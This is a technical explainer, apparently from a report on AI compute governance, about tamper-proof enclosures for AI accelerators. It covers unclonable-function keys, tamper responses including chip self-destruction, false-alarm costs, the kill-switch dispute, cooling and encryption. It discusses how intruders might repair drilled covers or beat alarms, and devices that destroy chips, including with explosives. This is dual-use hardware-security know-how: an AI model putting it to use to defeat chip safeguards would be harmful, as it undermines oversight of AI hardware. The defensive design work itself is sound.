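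Unlike a mesh in resin, a case with a radio sensor can be opened for repairs and closed again, after which someone records a new reference pattern. A company protecting its own secrets can have its technicians do this. But if the owner of a governable chip could record a new reference, they could tamper with the server first, and the sensor would then register the altered server as normal. The verifier would have to authorise each new reference, and would need some other evidence that no one had tampered with the server during the repair.

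The radio needs a battery for the same reason the mesh does. Staat and colleagues say that the system must treat even a temporary loss of power as an intrusion, because nobody can tell what happened while the power was off.

### How random variation becomes a key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) offers a way to do without the battery, because it regenerates the key from manufacturing variations at each start.

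The most familiar kind of physical unclonable function uses ordinary memory cells. When a chip powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any software writes to it. Small random differences between the transistors in each cell mean that most cells settle at the same value every time. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip, and even the manufacturer cannot choose it or reproduce it in another chip.

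Some cells have no strong preference, though, and heat and age affect others, so the reading differs slightly from one startup to the next. But a key with even one wrong bit is useless. A *fuzzy extractor*, a method that Yevgeniy Dodis, Leonid Reyzin and Adam Smith published in 2004, turns these noisy readings into the same key each time.

When the manufacturer first measures the PUF, a step called enrolment, the device creates and stores helper data, which does not have to be secret. The device later combines this data with a fresh reading to correct the reading's errors.

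The example below uses a six-bit reading, *w*, and a simple error-correcting code that repeats each bit three times. At enrolment, the device picks two random bits, here 1 and 0, and encodes them as *c* = 111 000. It then stores *h* = *w* ⊕ *c*, which has a 1 wherever *w* and *c* differ.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Enrolment reading, *w* | 101 110 |
| Random codeword, *c* | 111 000 |
| Helper data, *h* = *w* ⊕ *c* | 010 110 |
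| Later reading, with the third bit wrong | 100 110 |
| Later reading ⊕ *h* | 110 000 |
| After a majority vote in each group of three | 111 000 |
| Corrected codeword ⊕ *h* | 101 110 |

The last line is the original reading. The device hashes it to produce the key and discards both when it no longer needs them.

Now suppose damage changes the later reading to 011 010. Combining it with the helper data gives 001 100, and the majority vote turns this into 000 000. The device recovers the wrong reading, and therefore the wrong key, because the vote can correct one changed bit in a group but not two.

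Error correction reduces secrecy because the helper data reveals information about the original reading. In the example, anyone who reads the helper data can narrow the original reading to four possibilities, one for each codeword, so the six measured bits yield at most two secret bits. If the PUF produces more 1s than 0s, the helper data can reveal still more.

Real devices need stronger codes than this. If each bit has a 5% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three bits gives the wrong answer about 0.7% of the time, so a 128-bit key would be wrong on about six starts in ten. Groups of 15 bits would reduce the failures to about one start in 40,000, but they would need 1,920 measured bits. They would also correct up to seven changed bits in every group, including any that an intruder had changed.

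This tolerance matters less for a PUF on a chip, which is mostly meant to avoid storing a key that someone could read with a microscope. A PUF made from memory cells usually cannot reveal tampering with other parts of the device. Immler and colleagues note that it also does not protect the data wires between chips or stop someone from probing the chip while it is running.

### Walls that contain the key

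The same method can protect a whole circuit board if the PUF is part of the enclosure. Damage to the walls then destroys the key even when the power is off, so the enclosure doesn't need a battery to keep a monitoring circuit running.

Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte's *Enclosure-PUF* demonstrated a version for ordinary computers that uses radio waves. Staat and colleagues warn that deriving a key this way requires analyzing how much randomness the radio pattern contains, which is difficult. Capacitance measurements have produced more detailed results. In *B-TREPID* (2018), Immler and colleagues introduced a battery-free envelope with a fine mesh of electrodes, made by a custom process. In 2019 they used standard flexible circuit boards, which many factories can make, and tested 115 covers.

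Each cover is 14 cm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It has two layers of 16 electrodes, separated by thin plastic. Each pair of crossing electrodes overlaps at about 1,800 points, which together have a capacitance of around 50 picofarads. Irregularities in the copper make this value vary by less than 0.3%, and the key comes from that variation.

The circuit isolates such a small effect by sending opposite signals into two neighbouring electrodes and measuring what remains on a third. The identical parts of the two capacitances cancel, leaving only their random difference. The device sorts each of the 128 resulting values per cover into one of 40 intervals, and the sequence of intervals forms the PUF reading.

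The helper data records how far each value was from the middle of its interval at enrolment. Suppose the intervals are 500 units wide and a value of 1,180 falls between 1,000 and 1,500. The middle is 1,250, so the device stores an offset of −70 and subtracts it from later readings, which moves the value back to the middle. The value then has to drift by 250 units before it lands in the wrong interval. Error correction deals with the few values that still drift too far.

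The team estimated that each value contains at least 3.46 bits of min-entropy, so an attacker's best guess at a single value would be right about one time in 11. The total for all 128 values is about 440 bits, before subtracting what the helper data and error correction reveal. Neighbouring values are slightly related, which lowers the total further.

When the device starts, it checks that no electrodes are broken or connected to each other, then derives its key and uses it to decrypt its software and data. While it runs, it keeps measuring the electrodes and erases its secrets if the values change too much or too quickly.

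The researchers then drilled into several covers, with the protective checks switched off so that they could study how much of the key survived. In their tests, a single hole 0.3 mm wide, the smallest that the design is meant to detect, changed at least 23 of the 128 values. They also repaired some of the damage to imitate a skilled attacker.

The last column below is a rough calculation of how much an attacker would still have to guess. It assumes that the attacker has read all the surviving values and the device's error correction can fix five wrong ones. In the temperature tests, typically no more than three to five values were wrong.

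| Damage | Values changed | Min-entropy destroyed | Left to guess after error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole | At least 23 | 80 bits | 62 bits |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | 62 bits | 45 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | 28 bits | 10 bits |

A computer testing a billion keys per second would need up to 146 years to guess 62 bits, ten hours to guess 45 bits and about a millionth of a second to guess 10. Immler and colleagues accept that, after the small repaired hole, an attacker who obtained the rest of the data could work out the missing part, but they doubt that anyone could obtain the rest through one such hole.

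Their strongest defence is a further check of the total capacitance at each crossing, which does not contribute to the key. This check would have detected both repaired holes. An attacker would then have to disguise the damage in two different measurements, or disable the check inside the chip that performs it. The researchers made the repairs easier for themselves, for example by doing some of the work on the large hole before mounting the cover. A real attacker would find the repairs harder, but might have better tools.

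The covers tolerated conditions too harsh for a battery-backed module. Three worked between −20 and 60 °C. After repeated heating and exposure to humid air at 90 °C, most values on the tested covers returned almost to their starting levels. The exceptions were in the folded edges, which the team had not yet fixed in place with resin. X-ray images showed the mesh clearly but nothing useful about the key.

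This was still a laboratory study of the top cover, and the device did not yet have its final resin and seams. The team aimed for security comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3 and did not claim to detect every hole smaller than 0.3 mm. It had not yet published its error-correction scheme.

### Noise, speed and keys in use

The designer of an enclosure PUF must decide how much change the device should tolerate. Wider intervals and stronger error correction help it start reliably in a warm room or after years of use, but they also help an intruder whose hole has changed only a few values. In the table above, correcting five errors reduced the protection against the small repaired hole from 28 bits to 10. Finer tracks would help because a hole of a given size would cut more of them, but they would also make more covers fail at the factory.

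Ageing can make a device's values drift, and Immler and colleagues suggest that the device could then enrol again in the field. With a governable chip, this would carry the same risk as recording a new radio reference, since the owner could drill through the cover before enrolling it again.

An enclosure PUF can also be too slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving a key from a PUF might take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The cover that Immler and colleagues tested took 384 milliseconds just to make the measurements for one key. While the device is running, an enclosure PUF therefore needs faster sensors alongside it, such as those that detect broken electrodes. These sensors can use the server's power supply, and a small energy reserve inside the enclosure can complete the erasure if someone disconnects the server.

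The enclosure PUF cannot respond to tampering while the power is off, so an intruder can work on it for months and stop whenever something goes wrong, with no consequence until the next start. A battery-backed mesh erases the keys as soon as the intruder makes a mistake. The enclosure PUF's security therefore depends entirely on the intruder being unable to repair the damage well enough to recover the key.

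Once the device has started, the key exists as ordinary electrical signals in wires and registers, the small memories inside a processor, where someone with access to the running chip might be able to probe it. Petrie and Aarne describe a partial remedy, the "strong" PUF, which can generate many different keys and so does not have to expose the same one repeatedly. But data encrypted with one key needs that same key every time it is decrypted, so a strong PUF does not remove the problem. They suggest instead arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires or registers without first destroying the PUF.

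This matters more for AI chips than for devices that are usually switched off. Owners run accelerators for as much of the day as they can, so the key would be in use almost all the time. The PUF would help mostly while the chips were in transit, in storage or out of service for repair.

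## What happens when tampering is detected

A tamper sensor protects a chip only if something acts on its alarm. The response can range from logging the event to destroying the accelerator. More severe responses prevent more kinds of misuse, but they also do more harm to an honest owner when the alarm is false.

### Five responses and their aims

| Response | Aim | What an intruder can still do | Recovery from a false alarm |
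|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Help an inspector work out what happened | Anything, until someone reads the record | None needed |
| Stop sending an "all OK" signal | Warn the verifier not to trust the chip | Use the chip and look for its secrets | Inspection |
| Erase keys and data | Protect secrets and prevent false attestations | Use the chip, if it can run without what it erased | Inspection and new keys |
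| Stop running until re-approved | Prevent unapproved use | Work on removing the lock | New licence |
| Destroy the accelerator | Prevent all future use | Salvage parts | New chip |

A log entry is enough for events that are probably harmless, such as a brief rise in temperature. The device should send a copy of the entry out of the enclosure immediately, because an intruder who gets inside may be able to alter the original.

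An intruder can silence an ordinary alarm by cutting the wire that carries its message. Petrie and Aarne suggest using an "all OK" signal, whose absence triggers the alarm. Like an attestation, each signal needs a signature and a number that has not been used before. The enclosure should also erase the signing key when it detects an intrusion, since someone who copied the key could keep sending "all OK" signals.

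A signal can also go missing because the network lost it. If 100,000 chips each send a signal every hour, the verifier should receive 876 million a year, and losing one in a million would produce 876 false warnings. Waiting for three missed signals in a row would remove nearly all of these if the losses were unrelated, but an intruder would have about three hours before anyone noticed.

### Why erasing keys may leave a working chip

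Erasure is the usual response in commercial security devices. Staat and colleagues call it "self-destruction", although the hardware survives.

Erasing a key is much faster than erasing the data it protects. If a server stores model weights in encrypted form, deleting a 32-byte key makes all of them unreadable. Unencrypted data in an accelerator's working memory takes longer to erase. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory and can transfer about three terabytes a second, so overwriting all of it would take at least 27 milliseconds. If someone cuts the power before it finishes, the overwriting stops. *CODIC* (2021) proposes memory that destroys its own contents when power returns, without waiting for a command. This protection depends on the circuit that detects the returning power.

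Erasing a chip's secrets does little against an owner who wants its computing power, because multiplying numbers requires no secret. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes an IBM coprocessor that wipes its data and burns fuses when someone tampers with it. This can protect the keys, but an intruder can still access the circuit.

A chip could be designed to disable itself by erasing something it needs to run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing the key required to start the GPU, or the calibration constants for the connections that carry data in and out. Petrie and Aarne see a weakness in relying on encrypted firmware, because a sophisticated owner needs only one unencrypted copy to unlock all its devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Constants that differ from chip to chip would be harder to replace, but an owner who obtained the calibration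 procedure could measure them again.

### Stopping until someone re-approves the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes in detail the design Ansari summarises, which has thousands of security blocks. The design works like a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when the operator lets go. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location.

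A block can contain a circuit that detects voltage or laser disturbances and resets the block's allowance to zero, so that suspected tampering stops the chip until a new licence arrives. The allowance is also zero when the chip powers up, and every operation subtracts one from it. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing a small but essential task, such as addition or routing data. To get a new licence, the block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.

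A false alarm therefore causes some downtime but doesn't destroy the owner's hardware. However, a locked chip is still intact, so a thief can keep trying to unlock it for as long as it remains valuable. Petrie's design defends against this by using many blocks, most of which the thief would have to disable without damaging the logic beside them. The main goal is to stop a covert, non-state project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie treats defending against a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious goal. The design does not yet have a prototype.

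It would also need a very reliable authoriser. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have a thousand blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Longer-lasting licences would reduce this load and allow more time to restore a broken connection, but would also let a stolen chip run longer.

### Ways to destroy an accelerator

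Petrie and Aarne discuss three ways to disable an accelerator permanently. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed self-destruct mechanisms as a research question, and researchers have answered only parts of it in published experiments.

**Stored charge.** Capacitors charge during normal operation and, after an alarm, release a damaging voltage into the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it needs only simple added circuits and no change to the accelerator die. The discharge would have to damage the accelerator itself, since an owner could replace a burnt-out part on the circuit board. Tada, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) designed a related circuit for a cryptographic processor. When a sensor raises an alarm, one inductor and one transistor produce a pulse of more than 10 volts that destroys the processor. Their circuit is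 built into the chip, so it supports the idea that overvoltage can destroy a chip, but not the claim that a manufacturer could add such a circuit later.

**Antifuses.** A designer could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and make it work only if they are in the right pattern. An alarm would trigger the writing of many more, which would ruin the pattern and stop the chip from working. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be highly effective but rule it out for existing chips because it has to be part of the design from the start. In discussing another use of antifuses, Petrie warns that an attacker might disable the high-voltage source used to write them.

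The closest demonstration is in *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, 2025). The dissertation reports the first self-destructing PUF shown to work in silicon, with measurements from test chips made with several processes, including TSMC's advanced 5 and 3 nanometre ones. *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) explains that the circuit applies 2.5 volts to transistors designed for less than one volt. The extra current displaces metal atoms until wires break, and the voltage breaks down the transistors' insulation.

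Hunt-Schroeder's circuit destroys the source of the key and leaves the computing logic intact. Destroying an accelerator's computing logic would be harder because the chip has many identical computing units and can work without some of them. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 main computing units switched on. To disable the chip, the damage would have to reach something every unit depends on.

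**Reactive material.** An electrical pulse would ignite a thin layer of this material on the surface of the die, and the heat would destroy the circuits underneath. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental. It is unclear whether a manufacturer could retrofit it. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* presents an add-on module that can sit on any chip without a special design. But Kan, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Energetic Micro-Self-Destruction Devices with Fast Responses*, say that such materials must be put inside the chip before packaging.

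Other groups have cracked silicon with materials that expand when heated. KAUST's *Self-destructible electronics is a Mission Impossible no more* (2017) describes a polymer that swells to about seven times its original volume. *Towards Transient Electronics through Heat Triggered Shattering of Off-the-Shelf Electronic Chips* (Pandey and Mastrangelo, 2022) describes putting an expanding filler into grooves in the back of ordinary chips.

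| Prototype | Method | Time to destroy the target |
|---|---|---|
| KAUST | Polymer expands above 80 °C | Under 10 seconds |
| Pandey and Mastrangelo | Filler expands at about 160–190 °C | 0.35–12 seconds |
| *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* | Reactive layer burns | A few milliseconds |
| Kan and colleagues | Small explosive charge | Within 30 microseconds |

A trigger temperature of 80 °C would be dangerous in an accelerator, which can get about that hot in normal use. To avoid shattering a working chip by accident, Pandey and Mastrangelo chose a filler that needs more heat. But a data-centre GPU loses its heat through the back of the silicon, where their grooves are, and they did not study packaging, power supply or reliability in a working chip. An explosive charge is much faster, but the owner would have to ship, store and service thousands of servers containing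 explosives.

These experiments targeted storage chips, pieces of silicon and small circuits. An accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and has a cooler pressed against it, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably any of these methods would destroy an accelerator, or how often they would do so by mistake.

### The race between the response and the intruder

A response works only if it finishes before the intruder can stop it. If the sensor takes *t*<sub>s</sub> to detect the intrusion and the response takes *t*<sub>r</sub>, the designer needs

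*t*<sub>s</sub> + *t*<sub>r</sub> < *t*<sub>a</sub>,

where *t*<sub>a</sub> is the time the intruder needs, after first disturbing the enclosure, to disable the sensor, its power or the trigger line. The cheaper radio sensor that Staat and colleagues tested took 700 milliseconds per measurement. Combined with a filler that takes ten seconds to shatter the chip, it would give an intruder more than ten seconds to cut the power to the heater. A capacitor connected to the same sensor would release its charge almost at once, and nobody could call the charge back.

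Kan and colleagues argue that even responses lasting milliseconds are too slow and risk leaking information. That may be true for a key that an intruder can read quickly. But removing a licence check takes an owner much more work after opening the enclosure, so a response lasting several seconds could be fast enough if its power supply and trigger line keep working.

*Chypothermia* (Dana, Butler et al., 2026) showed on commercial chips that physical attacks can defeat an alarm before it erases secrets, partly because designers must set sensor thresholds loosely enough to avoid false alarms.

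The safest responses require no action from the device. Volatile memory loses its keys without power, an "all OK" signal stops when the transmitter does, and the allowance in Petrie's blocks is zero after a restart. Destruction, however, needs energy at the moment of the attack, so the enclosure has to contain a reserve, and an intruder might wait for it to run down. A designer can prevent this by triggering destruction before the reserve runs too low, but then a chip left in storage too long will destroy itself.

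Letting each sensor start the response by itself, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, also prevents an intruder from blocking the response by disabling one controller. O'Gara and colleagues propose having different protections check and trigger one another so that an attacker cannot study them one at a time.

More triggers also mean more false alarms. In this invented example, each trigger has a 10% chance of missing an intrusion and a 1% chance of misfiring during a power disturbance. The triggers fail independently.

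| Arrangement | Intrusions missed | Disturbances that cause a false response |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 10% | 1% |
| Three triggers, any one is enough | 0.1% | 3% |
| Three triggers, at least two must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of the three triggers to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than relying on a single trigger. But the component that counts the votes becomes a new target, and the same power disturbance may well affect all three triggers. A designer could instead let any one trigger erase the keys and require two to destroy the chip. If one sensor gave a false alarm, the owner would need to have the chip inspected and new keys installed.

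### What false alarms would cost

Temperature is a common cause of false alarms, both in battery-backed enclosures and in other designs. Moore describes a circuit from Columbia University that detects a probe touching the wires between a processor and its memory. The first version gave false alarms at high temperatures and missed attacks below room temperature, so the team added a temperature sensor that adjusts the detection threshold.

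Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips in separate enclosures, and each enclosure destroys its contents by mistake once in 1,000 years on average. The owner would lose about 100 chips a year. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, replacing them would cost $3 million a year, or 0.1% of the fleet's value.

If each enclosure holds 72 chips and has the same rate of false alarms, there are about 1,389 enclosures, and on average 1.4 of them misfire each year. The average loss is still 100 chips a year, but the chips are lost in blocks of 72. The owner would lose nothing in about one year out of four, and at least 216 chips in about one year out of six.

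At this rate, false alarms would hardly affect a large training run. An owner training on 16,000 separately enclosed chips for 54 days should expect two or three. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta had 466 interruptions of all kinds when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on that many chips for 54 days. If each enclosure instead had a false alarm once in ten years, the run would have more than 200, and an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 10,000 chips a year.

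A manufacturer would need a large trial to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. To be 95% confident that an enclosure averages no more than one false alarm in 1,000 years, it would need about 3,000 enclosure-years without one, for example 3,000 enclosures running for a year. The trial could use dummy chips, or record each trigger without destroying anything.

Even a successful trial might miss the most expensive failure. The calculation assumes that enclosures misfire independently, but a cooling breakdown could heat thousands of them and make them misfire together. An owner could go years with almost no false alarms and then lose a whole data centre in an afternoon.

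### The dispute over kill switches

An enemy, a criminal or the authoriser could also misuse a function that disables chips. *Provably safe systems* (2023) acknowledges that destructive elements make physical attacks less rewarding but could be used to deny service to legitimate users.

This became a diplomatic issue on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered in a blog post that its GPUs contain no kill switches, spyware or backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

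Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also addresses American policymakers who want such controls. Reber writes that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argues that a built-in control would be a gift to hackers and a single point of failure, and points out that GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. He compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He accepts features such as remotely wiping a phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

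Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, but its point about single failures is serious. Publishing the design and getting the buyer's consent would answer the complaint about secrecy, but would not help if someone stole or destroyed the keys that control the chips. Petrie accepts that destroying all the licensing keys would permanently disable every chip that depends on them, while a thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences. He recommends encrypted backups in widely separated places and different keys for different batches of chips.

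**Approval by several parties** is another of Petrie's safeguards. A licence would be valid only if enough independent parties signed it. This makes forgery harder, but it can also make it easier to shut down a chip that stops without a licence. The table shows the choices for five parties with one key each.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence | Parties that can block all licences by refusing to sign |
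|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | Four |
| Three | Three | Three |
| Four | Four | Two |
| Five | Five | One |

A country will want a high number in the first column if it fears unlicensed AI development by its rivals, and a low one if it fears losing its own data centres. Three out of five gives the two risks equal weight, but any three parties could still shut down the chips of the other two.

**Purely local triggers** would prevent anyone from setting off the tamper response remotely. To achieve this, Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor. Such a response cannot enforce a licence by itself, but it can protect the part of the chip that does. Buyers would need to check for hidden remote triggers, for instance by taking apart a random sample of chips.

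Local triggers may still be vulnerable to remote sabotage. If overheating triggers self-destruction, a hacker who gets into a data centre's cooling controls can destroy the chips without touching an enclosure. It would be safer if heat and power disturbances only paused the chip or erased its keys, and only physical damage to the enclosure could trigger destruction.

**Evidence without disablement** uses an enclosure that only records intrusion. A saboteur cannot disable the chip by triggering a tamper response, and a false alarm leads only to an inspection for the owner. This is enough to verify past use, but it cannot constrain a government that openly leaves an agreement.

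Petrie and Aarne also describe a compromise, in which the chip keeps a minimum level of performance that no later update can take away. Hospitals and other ordinary users could then keep working during a dispute. The parties would have to agree on a minimum low enough to leave something to enforce but high enough to be reassuring. If someone found a security flaw in the guaranteed mode, the manufacturer could not fix it without the owner's cooperation.

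## Fitting protection to AI servers

A cryptographic coprocessor is fairly easy to enclose. It is usually a single card, and a card that takes all its power from a standard server slot gives off at most 75 watts. It exchanges little data with its host computer, and its owner can throw it away when it fails. An AI accelerator gives off far more heat, exchanges hundreds of gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, and sits in a server that technicians expect to open. A designer therefore cannot simply enlarge the coprocessor's enclosure to fit it.

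### Getting the heat out

Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) puts the power draw of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, which hold 72 accelerators each, at about 120 to 140 kilowatts. That is 1,700 to 1,900 watts per accelerator, including its share of the processors, switches and other parts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which has to cross any boundary the designer puts around the chips.

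One place for the boundary is between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block that carries heat away into the coolant. A layer there would cover the back of the silicon, which an ordinary on-chip shield leaves exposed. But the layer also makes the chip hotter, by

Δ*T* = *q*·*d*/*k*,

where *q* is the heat flowing through each square metre, *d* the layer's thickness and *k* its thermal conductivity. Suppose 1,200 watts leave through 16 square centimetres of silicon, roughly the area of the B200's two dies. Then *q* is 750,000 watts per square metre. The plastic cover that Immler and colleagues tested is about a quarter of a millimetre thick, and ordinary plastic film has a conductivity of around 0.2 watts per metre per degree. Such a layer would make the chip more than 900 °C hotter. The same thickness of aluminium nitride, a ceramic that conducts heat well but not electricity, would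 add only about 1 °C, plus the resistance of the extra joints. A protective layer in this position is therefore physically possible, but its sensing tracks would need a very different material from the plastic in today's meshes.

The alternative is to enclose the cold plate as well and let the coolant carry the heat out through openings in the enclosure wall. The size of the openings then depends on the coolant. To remove 130 kilowatts with air that warms by 15 °C, fans would have to move about seven cubic metres a second, which would require 1.4 square metres of openings at an air speed of five metres a second. Water that warms by 10 °C would need to flow at only three litres a second, which a pipe 4.5 centimetres wide could carry. Liquid cooling, which these racks need anyway, therefore makes them much easier to enclose.

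Air-cooled servers are still in use, and some security devices have vents. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*, a manual for a box that stores cryptographic keys, describes baffles behind the vents that stop people from inserting objects. The outer box reacts to tampering, but the FIPS 140 Level 3 certification covers only a smaller module inside it. For AI servers, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape. Openings can also let sound and radio signals out. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design's requirements, Davidad proposes masking these signals with ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise.

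Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to take liquid through the wall, which the table compares with a layer under the cold plate.

| Design | What crosses the boundary | Main weakness | Effect on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin layer under the cold plate | Heat | Must conduct heat very well and fit each chip exactly | Technicians can replace the cold plate |
| Coolant tubes through the wall | Coolant | Each tube is a possible way in for a tool | Pumps stay outside, but a leak inside means opening the enclosure |
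| Sealed loop with a heat exchanger at the wall | Heat | The exchanger makes the chips run slightly hotter | The inner pump can also fail |

Tubes look like the best compromise for racks that already use liquid. Someone who pushes a tool up a tube still has to cut through its wall to reach the electronics, and the leak would be easy to detect. The sealed loop offers no such way in, but it puts a pump with moving parts inside a box that nobody is supposed to open.

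### Where to put the boundary

An enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole data centre. In Nvidia's GB200 racks, each board carries two accelerators and a main processor, and each tray holds two boards. The accelerators exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between its own chips, and a separate network connects the racks. PCIe is the slower, standard connection between an accelerator and the rest of a server.

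| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Attack surface | Traffic to encrypt | Adding it to existing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with its memory | 1 | Very small, needs specialised tools | NVLink and processor links | Very difficult |
| Board | 2 | Small, but with many connectors | NVLink and network | Difficult, must fit each board |
| Tray | 4 | A flat case with cables and coolant tubes | NVLink and network | Easier, if the tray keeps its standard size |
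| Rack | 72 | About nine square metres of wall | Network | Easier still |
| Building | Tens of thousands | Doors, deliveries and staff | Outside connections | Easiest |

If the boundary surrounds only the silicon die and leaves out the memory beside it, the memory traffic needs encryption too.

Large enclosures are quicker to develop because they do not have to fit a particular chip, but they also make each breach more valuable. In the earlier invented example, unrestricted use of a chip was worth $20,000, so an attack costing more than that was unprofitable. For a rack of 72 chips, a breach would have to cost more than $1.44 million to be unprofitable, and for a building with 100,000 chips, more than $2 billion. These figures assume that one breach gives the intruder unrestricted use of every chip inside. If each chip also has its own guarantee processor, the intruder has to defeat those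 one by one, which raises the cost per chip again.

Wrapping a whole rack would also take nearly 480 of Immler and colleagues' 14-centimetre covers, compared with 144 to put one above and one below each of its 72 chips.

The manufacturer can also add a chip-sized enclosure early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert the unprotected chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic inside it would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam. They would still put a larger enclosure around it to make those tools harder to position. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also layers its boundaries to protect model weights, combining a guarded building and shielded racks with accelerators that decrypt data only internally and encrypt it again before it leaves. In that case, the owner wants the protection to work and can supply the guards.

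### What encryption costs

Smaller enclosures need more encryption, because more of the traffic between chips passes through places where an intruder could read or change it. Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost for an H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations a second. Encrypting a byte with AES-256, a standard cipher, takes roughly 50 operations. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as many again, for a total of 75. If *B* is the number of bytes that cross the boundary each second, the share of the chip's computing capacity needed is

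75·*B* / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>).

| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Share of computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% |

(Petrie and Aarne's own PCIe calculation prints the memory bandwidth by mistake, but their answer of 0.5% matches the 128 gigabytes they give elsewhere.)

These order-of-magnitude figures are calculated as if the chip's arithmetic units did the encryption, whereas a designer would normally add dedicated circuits. Petrie and Aarne suggest AES-GCM, a way of using the cipher that lets a chip do most of the calculation before the data arrives, so that the encryption itself adds almost no delay. But the chip must never use the same starting number twice with one key, because a single repeat could let an attacker work out secret information.

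Network cards already encrypt up to 100 gigabytes a second, which suits a protective boundary around the whole rack. Encrypting one H100's NVLink traffic would take the capacity of nine such cards, and as of April 2025 Nvidia had published no details of how it might do this. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, has since announced, in March, that it had encrypted the traffic between B200 chips in a production system with "near native performance". VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack encrypts all its internal connections. Encrypting these connections removes one of the main arguments for enclosing a whole rack, though it does not stop anyone from tampering with the chips at either end.

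A breach can still expose data from chips outside the broken enclosure. AI chips often send the same data to many others, so Petrie and Aarne propose giving each sender one key, shared with all its approved recipients. Anyone who breaks into one recipient can then read everything its senders encrypt with those keys and forge messages in their names. If senders occasionally signed a summary of their messages with a private key, that would limit forgery, but the attacker could still read the data. Some network switches add up numbers from many chips, so they have to decrypt the data and need their own protection.

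If the hardware cannot encrypt everything, it can authenticate a secret, random selection of the data blocks. Every block carries what looks like a signature, so an attacker cannot tell which signatures are real. If the recipient checks 1% of blocks, an attacker who alters one block has a 99% chance of escaping notice, but altering 500 reduces that chance to less than 1%. This protects large computations from undetected changes with little overhead, but leaves all the data readable.

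### Repairs inside a sealed box

Data-centre hardware fails often enough to make sealed enclosures a problem. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run used about 16,000 H100s for 54 days, or about 2,370 chip-years, and was interrupted 466 times. That is roughly 0.2 interruptions per chip per year, or 14 a year for every 72 chips. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Even if all 466 were unexpected, confirmed hardware problems caused at most 363 of them, which is 0.15 per chip per year, or 11 a year for every 72 chips.

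Many of these faults would not require anyone to open an enclosure. A restart may clear the error, the broken part may be a cable outside the enclosure, or the software may work around a dead chip. The table applies the hardware rate to sealed racks of 72 chips and shows how much the number of openings depends on the share of faults that require one.

| Hardware faults that need opening | Openings per rack per year | Racks still unopened after three years | Openings per year for 100,000 chips |
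|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | Practically none | 15,300 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 4% | 1,530 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 72% | 153 |

The true share is unknown, and the H100 rate is only a rough guide to newer racks, which have denser wiring and more coolant connections. Counting interruptions may also understate the repair work, because a failed fan or backup power supply may not interrupt a training run, but someone still has to replace it.

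**Spare capacity** is one way to keep a rack closed. Solid-state drives, for example, contain extra memory and stop using the parts that wear out. If each of the faults in the 10% row permanently disabled one chip, about three of the 72 chips would fail in three years, and a rack that could spare six would have a 96% chance of staying closed for that period. Across 1,389 racks, this would cut openings from about 1,530 a year to about 20.

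Six spare chips out of 72 is 8%, though the loss would be nearer 2% if the owner could use the spares until other chips failed. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think AI developers might accept extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if leaders strongly support the scheme. Spare chips do not help if a shared part such as a coolant pipe fails. They also suit some networks better than others. Nvidia's racks connect every chip through central switches, so the rest can keep working when one fails. Google's accelerators form a grid in which each chip passes data to its neighbours, so one failure complicates the routing.

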